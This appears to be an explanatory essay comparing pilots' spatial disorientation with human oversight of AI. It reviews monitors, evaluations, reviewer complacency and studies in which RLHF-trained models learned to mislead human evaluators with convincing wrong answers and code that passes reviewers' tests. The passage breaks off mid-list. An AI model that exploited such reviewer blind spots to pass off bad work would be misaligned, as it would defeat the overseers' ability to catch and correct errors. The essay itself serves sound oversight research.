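# When human overseers should trust instruments over their own intuitions about AI behavior

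## Why pilots learn to fly against their own sense of balance

A human overseer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system watches what it does, is responsible for noticing bad behavior, and has the power to stop it. Some of what overseers know comes from their impression, which is their own unaided sense of whether the AI is behaving well, formed by reading its output or using it. The rest comes from instruments, which are automated indicators of AI behavior, such as a suite of tests or a second program that reads what the first one does. When an impression and an instrument conflict, the overseer has to act on one of them.

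Pilots have faced a similar choice between intuition and instruments for about a century. In cloud or on a dark night, a pilot can feel level while the aircraft is turning, and a dial on the panel shows the turn. Until the 1930s, many aviators thought an experienced pilot with good instincts could still fly straight and level inside a cloud. The US Air Force pilot Chapa recounts in *Trust and Tech* (2021) that many pilots who saw the compass begin to rotate in cloud were so sure of their heading that they concluded clouds contained magnetic fields. In 1929, Lieutenant Jimmy Doolittle completed a whole flight, including the landing, with a hood over the cockpit and only the instruments in view. A 1954 experiment that pilots still quote put the life expectancy in cloud of a pilot without instrument training at 178 seconds.

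Pilots learn instrument discipline, the habit of acting on a validated instrument even while their own sense of balance contradicts it. Whether overseers of AI should adopt a similar habit depends a good deal on why the pilot's sense fails.

### How a steady turn stops being felt

Spatial disorientation is a false sense of one's position or motion relative to the earth. Much of it starts in the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear. Each ear has three semicircular canals, which respond to rotation, and two otolith organs, which respond to linear acceleration and gravity. On the ground and in clear air, vision corrects the errors these organs make. When the horizon disappears, the brain has to rely on them much more.

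A canal is a curved tube of fluid with hair-like detectors attached to its wall. When the head begins to turn, the wall moves at once and the fluid lags behind, which bends the hairs. According to *Spatial Disorientation*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, once the turn settles at a constant rate, the fluid catches up, the hairs straighten, and the sensation of turning ends. The canal responds only to changes in rotation, so its signal in a steady turn is the same as at rest.

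SKYbrary puts the time for this at around 30 seconds. Duran, in *Spatial Disorientation*, a short article for pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives 10 to 20. Here is a left turn in cloud, flown by feel:

| What the aircraft does | What the canal fluid does | What the pilot feels |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls left and starts to turn | Lags behind the canal wall | A bank and turn to the left |
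| Holds the turn for half a minute | Moves with the wall | Straight and level flight |
| Rolls back to level | Lags in the opposite sense | A bank and turn to the right |
| Rolls left again, because the pilot "corrects" | Lags, then catches up again | Straight and level flight |

By the last row the pilot has put the aircraft back into the turn it had just left, and feels better for it.

A turn can also begin without the pilot feeling it. The canals don't detect rotation slower than about 2 degrees per second, according to Duran, or 2.5, according to Kim and Kirollos (2026) in *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft*, a review for the Canadian defence research agency. An aircraft that rolls left at 1.5 degrees per second reaches a 30-degree bank in 20 seconds, and the pilot's canals register none of it. If the pilot then glances at the attitude indicator,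 which shows bank and pitch against an artificial horizon, and quickly levels the wings, the canals detect only the roll to the right. The pilot feels that the right wing is down even though the aircraft is level, and Duran warns that this sensation can linger for a long time.

Pilots call this the leans. Macknik and Gayles, in *Aviator's Dilemma* (2012), say the name comes from pilots leaning their heads, as a remedy, until the feeling matches the instruments. SKYbrary applies the term to the fading sensation of the turn, while Kim and Kirollos use it only for the false sense of tilt afterwards. They attribute this tilt partly to the otoliths, which adapt to a long bank and then produce an aftereffect in the opposite direction.

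The leans are unpleasant, but a pilot who knows about them can fly through them. A pilot who doesn't can enter a graveyard spiral, which begins with a bank that the pilot has stopped feeling. A banked wing directs part of its lift sideways, and at 60 degrees of bank only half of the lift acts upward. The nose drops and the speed builds. The pilot notices the descent, believes the wings are level, and pulls back to raise the nose, which would be right if they were. In a bank, though, pulling back mostly tightens the turn. The tighter turn drops the nose further, the pilot pulls harder, and unless something interrupts this cycle, the aircraft spirals into the ground. According to Macknik and Gayles, investigators concluded that John F. Kennedy Jr. felt he was flying straight while he was turning when his aircraft crashed off Martha's Vineyard in 1999.

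### Why acceleration feels like a climb

The otolith organs fail for a different reason. Each has a weighted membrane that slides over hair cells when the head tilts. The membrane slides the same way when the head speeds up, because gravity and acceleration have the same effect on a mass (Einstein's equivalence principle). The organ senses only the sum of the two forces, so greater sensitivity would not help it separate them.

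The size of the error follows from simple geometry. Take an aircraft in level flight that gains speed at 0.2 g, or about 2 meters per second every second. Gravity pulls the pilot down with a force of 1 g, and the acceleration presses the pilot back into the seat with 0.2 g. Together they make a single force of √(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02 g, which points down and slightly backward, at an angle α from the vertical:

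tan α = 0.2 / 1, so α = arctan 0.2 ≈ 11.3°

A pilot sitting in a parked aircraft with its nose 11.3 degrees up would feel a force from the same direction, only 2 percent weaker. So the level, accelerating aircraft feels as if it were pitched up by about 11 degrees. With an acceleration of 0.5 g, the angle would be about 27 degrees. This is the somatogravic illusion. The calculation assumes that the brain attributes the whole backward shift to gravity, and people differ in how strongly they feel the illusion.

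*Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation* (Carriot, Mackrous and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual account of why the brain mistakes acceleration for tilt. Ordinarily, the brain can use signals from the semicircular canals to distinguish the two. The canals register rotation when the head tilts, so if they register none, the brain can infer that the body is speeding up. During a long acceleration this check weakens, because any canal signal dies away after the first moments while the otolith signal continues. The brain then relies on expectation. People on the ground tilt all the time but almost never undergo a long horizontal acceleration without seeing anything move, so the brain interprets the signal as tilt. Carriot and colleagues call the illusion a predictable result of a strategy that is otherwise optimal.

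A pilot who trusts the feeling pushes the nose down. The aircraft then speeds up, which strengthens the feeling of climbing and can lead the pilot to push again. Investigators thought this may have contributed to the loss of a Boeing 767 near Houston in February 2019. The first officer had accidentally selected the automatic go-around mode without either pilot noticing, and responded by pushing the nose down harder and harder.

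Neither good health nor flying skill protects pilots from disorientation. Kim and Kirollos note that air forces have dropped formal vestibular screening as a countermeasure because people with normal balance organs are susceptible too. In the surveys they compile, 76 percent of 2,582 US Air Force respondents had experienced the leans, as had 92 percent of a much smaller British sample and 41 percent of a Polish one. *Crash Prediction Using Deep Learning in a Disorienting Spaceflight Analog Balancing Task* (2022) cites estimates that 90 to 100 percent of pilots have been disoriented at some time.

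### Disorientation with and without awareness

Aviation medicine classifies disorientation by how much the pilot knows about it. In Type I, or unrecognized, disorientation, the pilot has a false sense of the aircraft's attitude and does not know that anything is wrong. In Type II, the pilot recognizes a conflict, typically between the feeling and the instruments, and can do something about it. In Type III, the pilot is incapacitated and cannot regain orientation, often while in great fear. Episodes usually start as Type I and become Type II, but rarely progress to Type III.

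Most fatal cases of spatial disorientation are ones the pilots don't recognize. In June 2023, a Canadian military Chinook helicopter flew into the Ottawa River during a night training exercise, killing both pilots. Investigators found that none of the four crew members had realized how low the helicopter was or how fast it was descending. By contrast, Macknik and Gayles describe a night flight into Iraq in which a Marine helicopter pilot flew through smoke from burning oil wells and knew he had the leans. The other pilot had vertigo, and they landed using an infrared display that showed a column of friendly vehicles on flat ground.

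Kim and Kirollos say that training to manage disorientation helps only once the pilot has recognized it, so training programs have aimed to turn Type I (unrecognized) disorientation into Type II (recognized). A pilot in Type I disorientation feels fine and has no reason to consult the attitude indicator. Pilots therefore learn to scan their instruments continually, whatever they feel, because checking only when in doubt would miss the most dangerous cases.

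Even Type II is hard to manage. Carriot and colleagues stress that the false sensation is coherent. The pilot has a definite feeling of climbing or banking, without the vagueness that might cause hesitation, and knowing that the feeling is false does not stop it. Duran advises pilots to make control inputs from the instruments and to be patient until the feeling passes.

### What the accident figures show

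The best recent count of fatal accidents involving spatial disorientation covers general aviation in the United States, meaning private and other civil flying outside the airlines. *Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents* (Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues, 2025) uses federal accident reports on fixed-wing aircraft and identifies 367 such accidents between 2003 and 2021, or 7.4 percent of all fatal general aviation accidents in the period. The accidents killed 741 people, 11 of them on the ground. In 161 of them, the pilot had planned to fly by sight but ended up in conditions that required instruments, and 127 of those pilots had no instrument rating.

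The share of fatal accidents has fallen over the long term, from 15.6 percent in 1970–1975. Within the newer period it trends slightly upward, with the highest figure, 12.8 percent, in the last year, 2021. I would not conclude much from that single year, since the figure for 2020 was 7.9 percent.

Disorientation accidents were fatal 94 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for general aviation accidents as a whole. The 94 percent figure may be somewhat too high. Baumgartner and colleagues note that investigators may be more likely to cite disorientation when no pilot survives to contradict them, which would leave non-fatal cases uncounted. Nobody has surveyed general aviation pilots to find out how often they become disoriented and recover.

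Disorientation's share of accidents is higher in military aviation, and the estimates vary more. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (2026) gives an estimate of 20 to 38 percent of fatal military accidents worldwide, and *Quantifying the Impact of Spatial Disorientation on Pilot Mental Workload and Attentional Focus* cites 43 percent of British military helicopter accidents, fatal or not, from 2000 to 2015. Kim and Kirollos tabulate older figures for single services that range from 4 percent of the most serious accidents (France, 2000–2004) to 56.5 percent of major ones (Greece, 1990–2005). Pilots' inner ears don't differ between countries, so a range that wide must come partly from differences in flying and in how investigators classify accidents. Kim and Kirollos think disorientation tends to be under-reported overall. The figures establish that it still kills trained people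 in large numbers, but they are too rough to give a precise count.

### The overseer's instruments

An AI overseer has no attitude indicator, but does have several kinds of instrument:

- A test suite runs fixed checks on what the AI has produced, such as whether a program it wrote returns the right answers.
- An evaluation puts the AI into prepared situations and scores what it does there.
- A monitor, usually itself an AI model, reads another system's actions or reasoning and flags suspect ones.
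- A readout of internal activity measures what happens inside the model while it works.

*Evaluation Techniques*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety center CeSIA, divides evaluation methods into behavioral ones, which study what a model does, and internal ones, which study how it does it. On its alignment research blog, the developer Anthropic gives a reason for wanting both: a model's outputs can appear benign even if the model didn't arrive at them for the right reason.

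Two numbers describe how well a person or instrument detects misbehavior. The hit rate is the share of bad cases flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged. Suppose an AI agent completes 200 tasks and misbehaves in 50 of them. A monitor that flags 40 of those 50 and 15 of the 150 harmless tasks has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Neither number means much alone, since a monitor that flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate.

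Hit rates and false alarm rates also apply to impressions, including a pilot's sense of balance. In a long, steady bank in cloud, that sense has a hit rate near zero for detecting the bank. Just after the pilot levels the wings, it gives a false alarm nearly every time. In daylight with a clear horizon, its record is good. Any claim that someone's judgment is reliable or unreliable should therefore state the conditions.

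### The comparison and its four premises

Several writers have drawn lessons for AI from aviation, mostly different ones. Chapa's comparison is the closest to the one here. He describes a pilot whose inner ear signals a right bank while the attitude indicator shows wings level, and asks how military operators can similarly learn when to trust AI. In his comparison, the AI is the instrument. For an overseer, the AI is more like the aircraft, and the instrument is a separate check on it. The US Air Force training magazine The Torch also looks back to the early days of flight in *To safely develop AI sense, look to lessons learned* (2024). War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* compares monitoring an AI system's "health" to aircraft practice and suggests monitoring the operators as well. An article in Communications of the ACM (2024) starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's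 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which is about people who supervise automatic controls, a problem related to disorientation. Mannan (2026), in *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks*, studies AI as an aid to people who are disoriented.

Applied to the overseer's impression, then, the comparison is an argument by analogy, and it is only as good as the likeness between the two cases. It needs four premises:

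1. The overseer's sense of good and bad behavior was formed in conditions different from those in which the overseer now uses it.
2. When that sense fails, it fails without an inner warning.
3. An independent indicator of the true state exists.
4. People can learn to act on that indicator while their own sense contradicts it.

It is well established that the vestibular system evolved for walking, running and climbing under constant gravity, conditions that do not hold in flight. People likewise learn to judge character and competence from experience with other people. The forum essay *The AI research process as incipient superintelligence* argues that the built-in heuristics humans use to read one another would not work at all on a non-human mind. It offers no measurements, and "not at all" seems too strong for language models, which learned from human writing and reproduce many human cues.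 The trouble may be that models reproduce these cues without what causes them in people. A person who explains a decision fluently has usually understood it, but fluency is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model.

Overseers also have an advantage over pilots, who cannot retrain their semicircular canals. An overseer's judgment improves with practice if somebody reports back which calls were wrong. That improvement may not last, however. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that each jump in AI capability raises the standard an overseer has to meet and takes away the practice that would help them meet it.

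Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that language models explain their work fluently, with hedges and caveats that make it sound as though something inside them were carefully checking it, but they are often bad at detecting their own errors. The overseer hears the caution and relaxes. This resembles Type I disorientation, but only partly, because Hallsworth also describes overseers who exhaust themselves suspecting a problem they cannot find. A pilot's error can also be calculated in advance, as with the 11 degrees above, whereas no formula gives the size or direction of an overseer's error, so someone has to measure it.

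I find the independent indicator the weakest part of the analogy. A traditional attitude indicator uses a spinning gyroscope, which has no fluid to catch up with a turn, so it does not fail when the inner ear does. Bank angle is also a physical quantity, so engineers can test the instrument against it on a bench. "Bad behavior" is harder to define, and the instruments for detecting it are often built from the same kind of model as the system they check. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether AI safety methods fail independently or together. In one method it covers, an AI evaluator gives feedback on another model during training. The two can start as copies of the same model, so both could inherit its blind spots. A monitor that reads the same persuasive text as the human overseer might also be misled by it.

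Even physical instruments fail. When ice blocks the tube that feeds an airspeed indicator, the reading can stay fixed as the aircraft speeds up or slows down, and then change with altitude. Hallsworth lists industrial cases, including the indicator at Three Mile Island that showed a valve closed while it was stuck open. Hallsworth also cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged that alarms of an American nuclear attack were false. Pilots give the attitude indicator precedence because testing has shown it to be reliable and because they can compare it with other instruments. An AI monitor would have to meet the same conditions before overseers gave it precedence over their own judgment.

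Pilots fly safely on instruments in cloud every day, many of them with the leans, so people can clearly learn to act against a strong sensation. The evidence on how well training works is more mixed. Carriot and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots flew better with repeated exposure to the somatogravic illusion but still did not recognize or report it. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* (2026) notes that disorientation accident rates have shown no downward trend in four decades, despite widespread training. The training may still have helped, since aircraft and missions changed over the same decades and nobody knows what the rate would have been without it. Pilots also need to read the instruments correctly, a separate skill that can fail under stress, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009. An overseer would need both the habit of following a reliable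 instrument and enough knowledge of it to notice when it has become unreliable.

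## Testing whether your own impression of an AI can be trusted

Whether an overseer should trust their impression of an AI depends on the task and on their history with it. They have to work this out in advance because they get no warning that an impression is about to become unreliable, whereas a pilot about to lose a reliable sense of balance can see the horizon disappear.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

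*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, is a standard account of when intuition works. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who judge well under pressure without comparing options. They expected to disagree but found that they agreed on most of the important points.

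Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. The answer is skilled only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, meaning it contains cues with a stable relationship to what the person is judging, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

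Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviewers later drew out the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Infants who are becoming ill look different, and the nurses had seen many of them. By contrast, stock pickers have nothing stable to learn, however many years they practice, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

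An overseer can turn both conditions into questions about a particular task. The table applies these questions to two invented tasks involving the same AI customer-service assistant. In the first, the overseer reads the assistant's replies to people asking where their parcel is. In the second, the overseer reads its activity summaries to judge whether it is misusing customers' data.

| Question | Replies about parcels | Misuse of customer data |
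|---|---|---|
| Do bad cases look different from good ones in what the overseer sees? | Yes, the tracking record is next to the reply | Seldom, since a summary that omits the misuse reads like an honest one |
| Do the signs stay the same over time? | Mostly, because parcels go missing in a few familiar ways | Nobody knows, and the next model may behave differently |
| Does the overseer hear about bad cases that got through? | Yes, customers write back | Only if somebody investigates |
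| Is the feedback quick and clear? | It comes within days | It may come months later or never |
| Has the overseer seen many confirmed bad cases? | Dozens | Perhaps none |

The parcel job passes the test. Someone who has done it for a year may well sense that a reply is wrong before finding the error, and should take that feeling seriously. The data job fails, chiefly because the overseer hears nothing after either a missed case or a harmless one. After a year without complaints, the overseer will feel experienced but will have learned almost nothing about data misuse.

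The same person can do both jobs, so it makes little sense to ask whether someone is a good judge of AI in general. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some tasks in a field but not others, and they think it is the rule. Auditors, for example, can be skilled with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. Someone may even be skilled at only part of the parcel job, because customers complain when the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, but few will complain when it wrongly grants one.

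Feeling sure of an impression is no substitute for asking these questions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt convinced that he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he remained convinced. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often reflects how well information fits together, whatever its quality. Language models are very good at producing coherent accounts.

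### When approval becomes a habit

The data job is hard because its bad cases are hard to see, but people also miss dangers in plain view. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) includes an experiment on this. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Under manual review, it prompts the user to approve or reject an action before it runs. In auto mode, a classifier (a monitor, in the terms used here) checks each action and blocks the risky ones.

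Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behavior the study was testing. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

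The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, and the testers caught only six that it had let through. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. With this many testers, chance would move their overall rate by only about 2 percentage points either way.

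Lapses of attention explain this better than lack of knowledge, since the commands were clearly dangerous and Anthropic describes the testers as professionals. Kahneman and Klein expected algorithms to beat people in two settings: when the cues are too weak for people to find or apply consistently, and when the cues are so reliable that nearly all the remaining errors come from lapses of attention. Permission prompts appear to belong to the second kind. The feedback is also misleading, because each harmless command a user approves reinforces the impression that approval is safe.

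The experiment has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the product's automatic mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The published catch rates come without false-alarm rates for the same sessions, and comparing a person with a classifier requires both. The drop to 5 percent might also be partly because the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt were the ones who clicked fastest.

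The experiment measured habitual approval, so 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how well a person would do when examining a single command that they know may be dangerous.

Anthropic's figures from ordinary use support this distinction. Users reject only 3 percent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections may reflect taste or scope rather than a mistake in the plan, and nobody has established how many of the rejected plans were bad. Still, users are evidently reading them. Plans come up less often than commands, and they describe the work in terms users can compare with what they wanted, which users know best. This suggests that overseers should spend their attention on a few decisions about aims and leave the many small approvals to an automated system that won't become less careful with repetition.

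Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions under manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model did the grading, but it comes from real work. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the changes affect important production systems.

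### Careful reviewers who feel sure and miss the defect

The best evidence here on people who were trying to check is a smaller experiment from October 2026. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. A silent defect broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks that every participant had to run. A visible failure made those checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

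Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, participants found and fixed 28. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79 percent) they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their situation was close to that of a pilot who is disoriented without knowing it. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect, so feeling sure was almost no indication of whether the code was right.

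In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks, but often it could not have exposed the defect. One task asked for code that kept a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example showed nothing wrong, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant.

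Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is a reason to value knowledge of the work over familiarity with the tool when choosing overseers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51.4 percent of silent defects (18 of 35), up from 27.8 percent (10 of 36). They checked about as often as before but recognized the defect more often. Kahneman and Klein's account predicts this kind of improvement from prompt, accurate feedback. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because no comparison group did both rounds without seeing results. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Feedback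 may therefore improve an overseer's judgment without improving their sense of when that judgment has failed.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That single success may have relaxed them. However, only six people were in the group with the intervening task, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but the researchers call it suggestive, which seems right. If it holds up, an overseer's alertness just after an incident will be a poor guide to their usual performance.

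### Fluent errors, training on approval, and persuasion

Reviewers look for the signs that go with mistakes in human work, such as a clumsy sentence, a contradiction or a program that crashes at once. More capable models leave fewer of these signs, and their remaining errors appear in work that otherwise looks competent.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false at that point. Participants judged correct assertions accurately 74 percent of the time and incorrect ones 49 percent of the time. Counting each rejection as a flag, their hit rate was 49 percent and their false-alarm rate was 26 percent, so their judgment carried some information, though not much. They were about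 equally confident when judging correct and incorrect assertions. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

Fluency is partly a by-product of skill, but training can also push a model toward errors that people overlook. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that look correct to a rater, so the model can score well with wrong answers that look right, even though the developer wants correct ones.

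Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared the same models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run with their own tests. Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness hardly improved. In one version of the question-answering experiment, reviewers approved 41.0 percent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent afterwards. They approved 29.6 percent of wrong programs before training and 47.9 percent afterwards.

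On the programming task, reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The model's wrong programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers usually look for first, and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

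Those were small models from 2023, and the reviewers were short of time, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. For the programming tasks, the researchers also approximated human approval by rewarding code that passed the two simplest available tests. Kaufman and Murali found in 2026 that people still struggle with wrong AI output in particular, but did not test whether training on approval is the reason.

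Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which experience builds wrong intuitions. They describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He was spreading the disease himself by examining patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, so his predictions came true. Similarly, when developers use people's approvals to train the next version of a model, a reviewer's mistakes can help produce a model that is better at getting past that reviewer, who then sees work that looks better and better.

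Models can also change people's opinions by arguing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much extra money for a children's charity as professional fundraisers did.

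Most of the AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. The AI replied almost instantly, averaged 294 words per message, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Listeners could hardly tell whether the claims were true. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

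Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could persuade the people who audit them, but they did not test it. Their listeners were members of the public discussing policy with an AI instructed to persuade them. An overseer who reads an agent's account of its own work is in a different position and may be more suspicious. The effects also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that helps little when an overseer has to approve an action within the hour. Two simple precautions seem reasonable, although nobody has tested them on overseers. An organization can limit how much an AI may write in defense of its own conduct, and the overseer can record a judgment of the actions before reading the AI's explanation.

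### Judging a system from a few answers

An accurate impression of one answer can still mislead an overseer who extends it to the next. Such inferences often fail with AI systems, although people make them about each other all the time. They assume that someone who can do calculus can do arithmetic, and that a colleague who is careful with small sums is probably careful with large ones.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A larger study, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, June 2024), collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on another question, and revised the estimate. In one pair of questions,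 Llama-2 (released in 2023) correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a soccer match. This raised people's expectations for a puzzle with almost the same wording, which the model then failed.

The researchers then built a statistical model of people's expectations and compared it with the performance of eight AI models. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best for a user who would rely on any answer more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who required 99 percent certainty. Its good answers led people to expect success where it then failed. The gap at 99 percent was small (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and all eight models are now old.

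Later work extends the finding from what a model can do to what it will choose. In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia had 300 people make economic choices, such as how much of a sum to gamble or give away, and then predict what the AI model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user (*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 2025). In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals also predicted that the AI would choose roughly as they had. Those with more experience of AI predicted no more accurately. A second group, who predicted other people's choices, projected their own preferences about as much but were considerably more accurate, presumably because other people are more like them than the AI is.

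He and colleagues use a simple model to show how this error can make a better AI more harmful. Here is a version with illustrative numbers. Suppose that the cost of a decision is the square of its error, and that following a default rule costs 1 on average. The AI misses the right answer by an amount b, so delegating costs b². A person who overestimates the AI's likeness to people perceives only part of the miss, say half:

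perceived cost = (0.5 × b)²

If b is 2.1, the perceived cost is about 1.10, which is worse than the default, so the person keeps the decision. If the developer improves the AI until b is 1.9, the perceived cost falls to about 0.90, and the person hands the decision over unless studying the problem would have an even lower cost. The true cost of handing it over is 1.9², or about 3.6, so the person ends up more than three times worse off than under the default rule, even though the AI has improved.

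People respond to errors they see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. A person who expected the same success rate to continue, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell as failures increased, but by only 6 cents instead of 20. Some of the low bidding may have been reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. The researchers also expected failures on easy diagrams to reduce bids more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

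These experiments cover factual questions, economic choices and diagrams. None tested the inference that matters most to an overseer, which is that an AI that is pleasant and honest in conversation will also behave well during long unattended work. There is little reason to expect people to be better at this inference, since they seldom find out whether they were right.

### Measuring an impression

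An overseer's impressions can be skilled where there is regularity and feedback, but testing whether they are requires comparing them with known answers. Ordinary work may include few confirmed bad cases, so a colleague can mix known bad examples, called seeded cases, in with the real ones. Anthropic used this method, as did Dissanayake and colleagues. The overseer records a verdict on each case before seeing any instrument's result, and the colleague then calculates the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

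The test should resemble the job. Anthropic's testers did much worse after their fiftieth prompt, so a short session with a fresh, forewarned reviewer would make the reviewer look more reliable than they are. The seeded cases should also include the kind of failure the overseer is there to catch, because someone who spots every broken program may still miss one that works but also copies a password.

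A small test can show that an overseer's impressions are unreliable, but confirming that they are reliable takes a larger one. Suppose an overseer catches 3 of 20 seeded cases. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run hit rate runs from about 3 to 38 percent, so the overseer is very probably missing most of them. Catching 18 of 20 is a good result, but the interval still extends down to about 68 percent. Results for different kinds of failure should be kept separate, because someone can be good at spotting one kind and poor at spotting another. The results also stop applying when a new model replaces the one that produced the cases.

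It is useful to record time spent as well as confidence. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. Participants' ratings of thoroughness were also somewhat informative when compared with their own usual ratings. An overseer who notices that a review was quicker and less thorough than usual therefore has a reason to go back to it, however confident they feel.

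Overseers can also check their impressions by judging a few old cases again. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test scores. The researcher built a simple formula to imitate each clinician, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they always gave the same answer to the same scores. An overseer who approves a transcript in March and rejects it in April has learned that their impression is inconsistent, even if nobody knows which verdict was right.

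## Testing whether an instrument measures what you need

The gyroscope in an attitude indicator keeps its orientation while the aircraft moves around it, so the display shows the actual bank and pitch. Many attitude indicators show a warning flag when the gyroscope loses power. An aircraft also doesn't learn to behave differently because of the indicator.

Instruments for AI have fewer of these advantages. Many are themselves trained models, so nobody can work out their accuracy from their design, and the systems they watch can adapt to them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The primer warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. An overseer can ask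 six questions about any of them:

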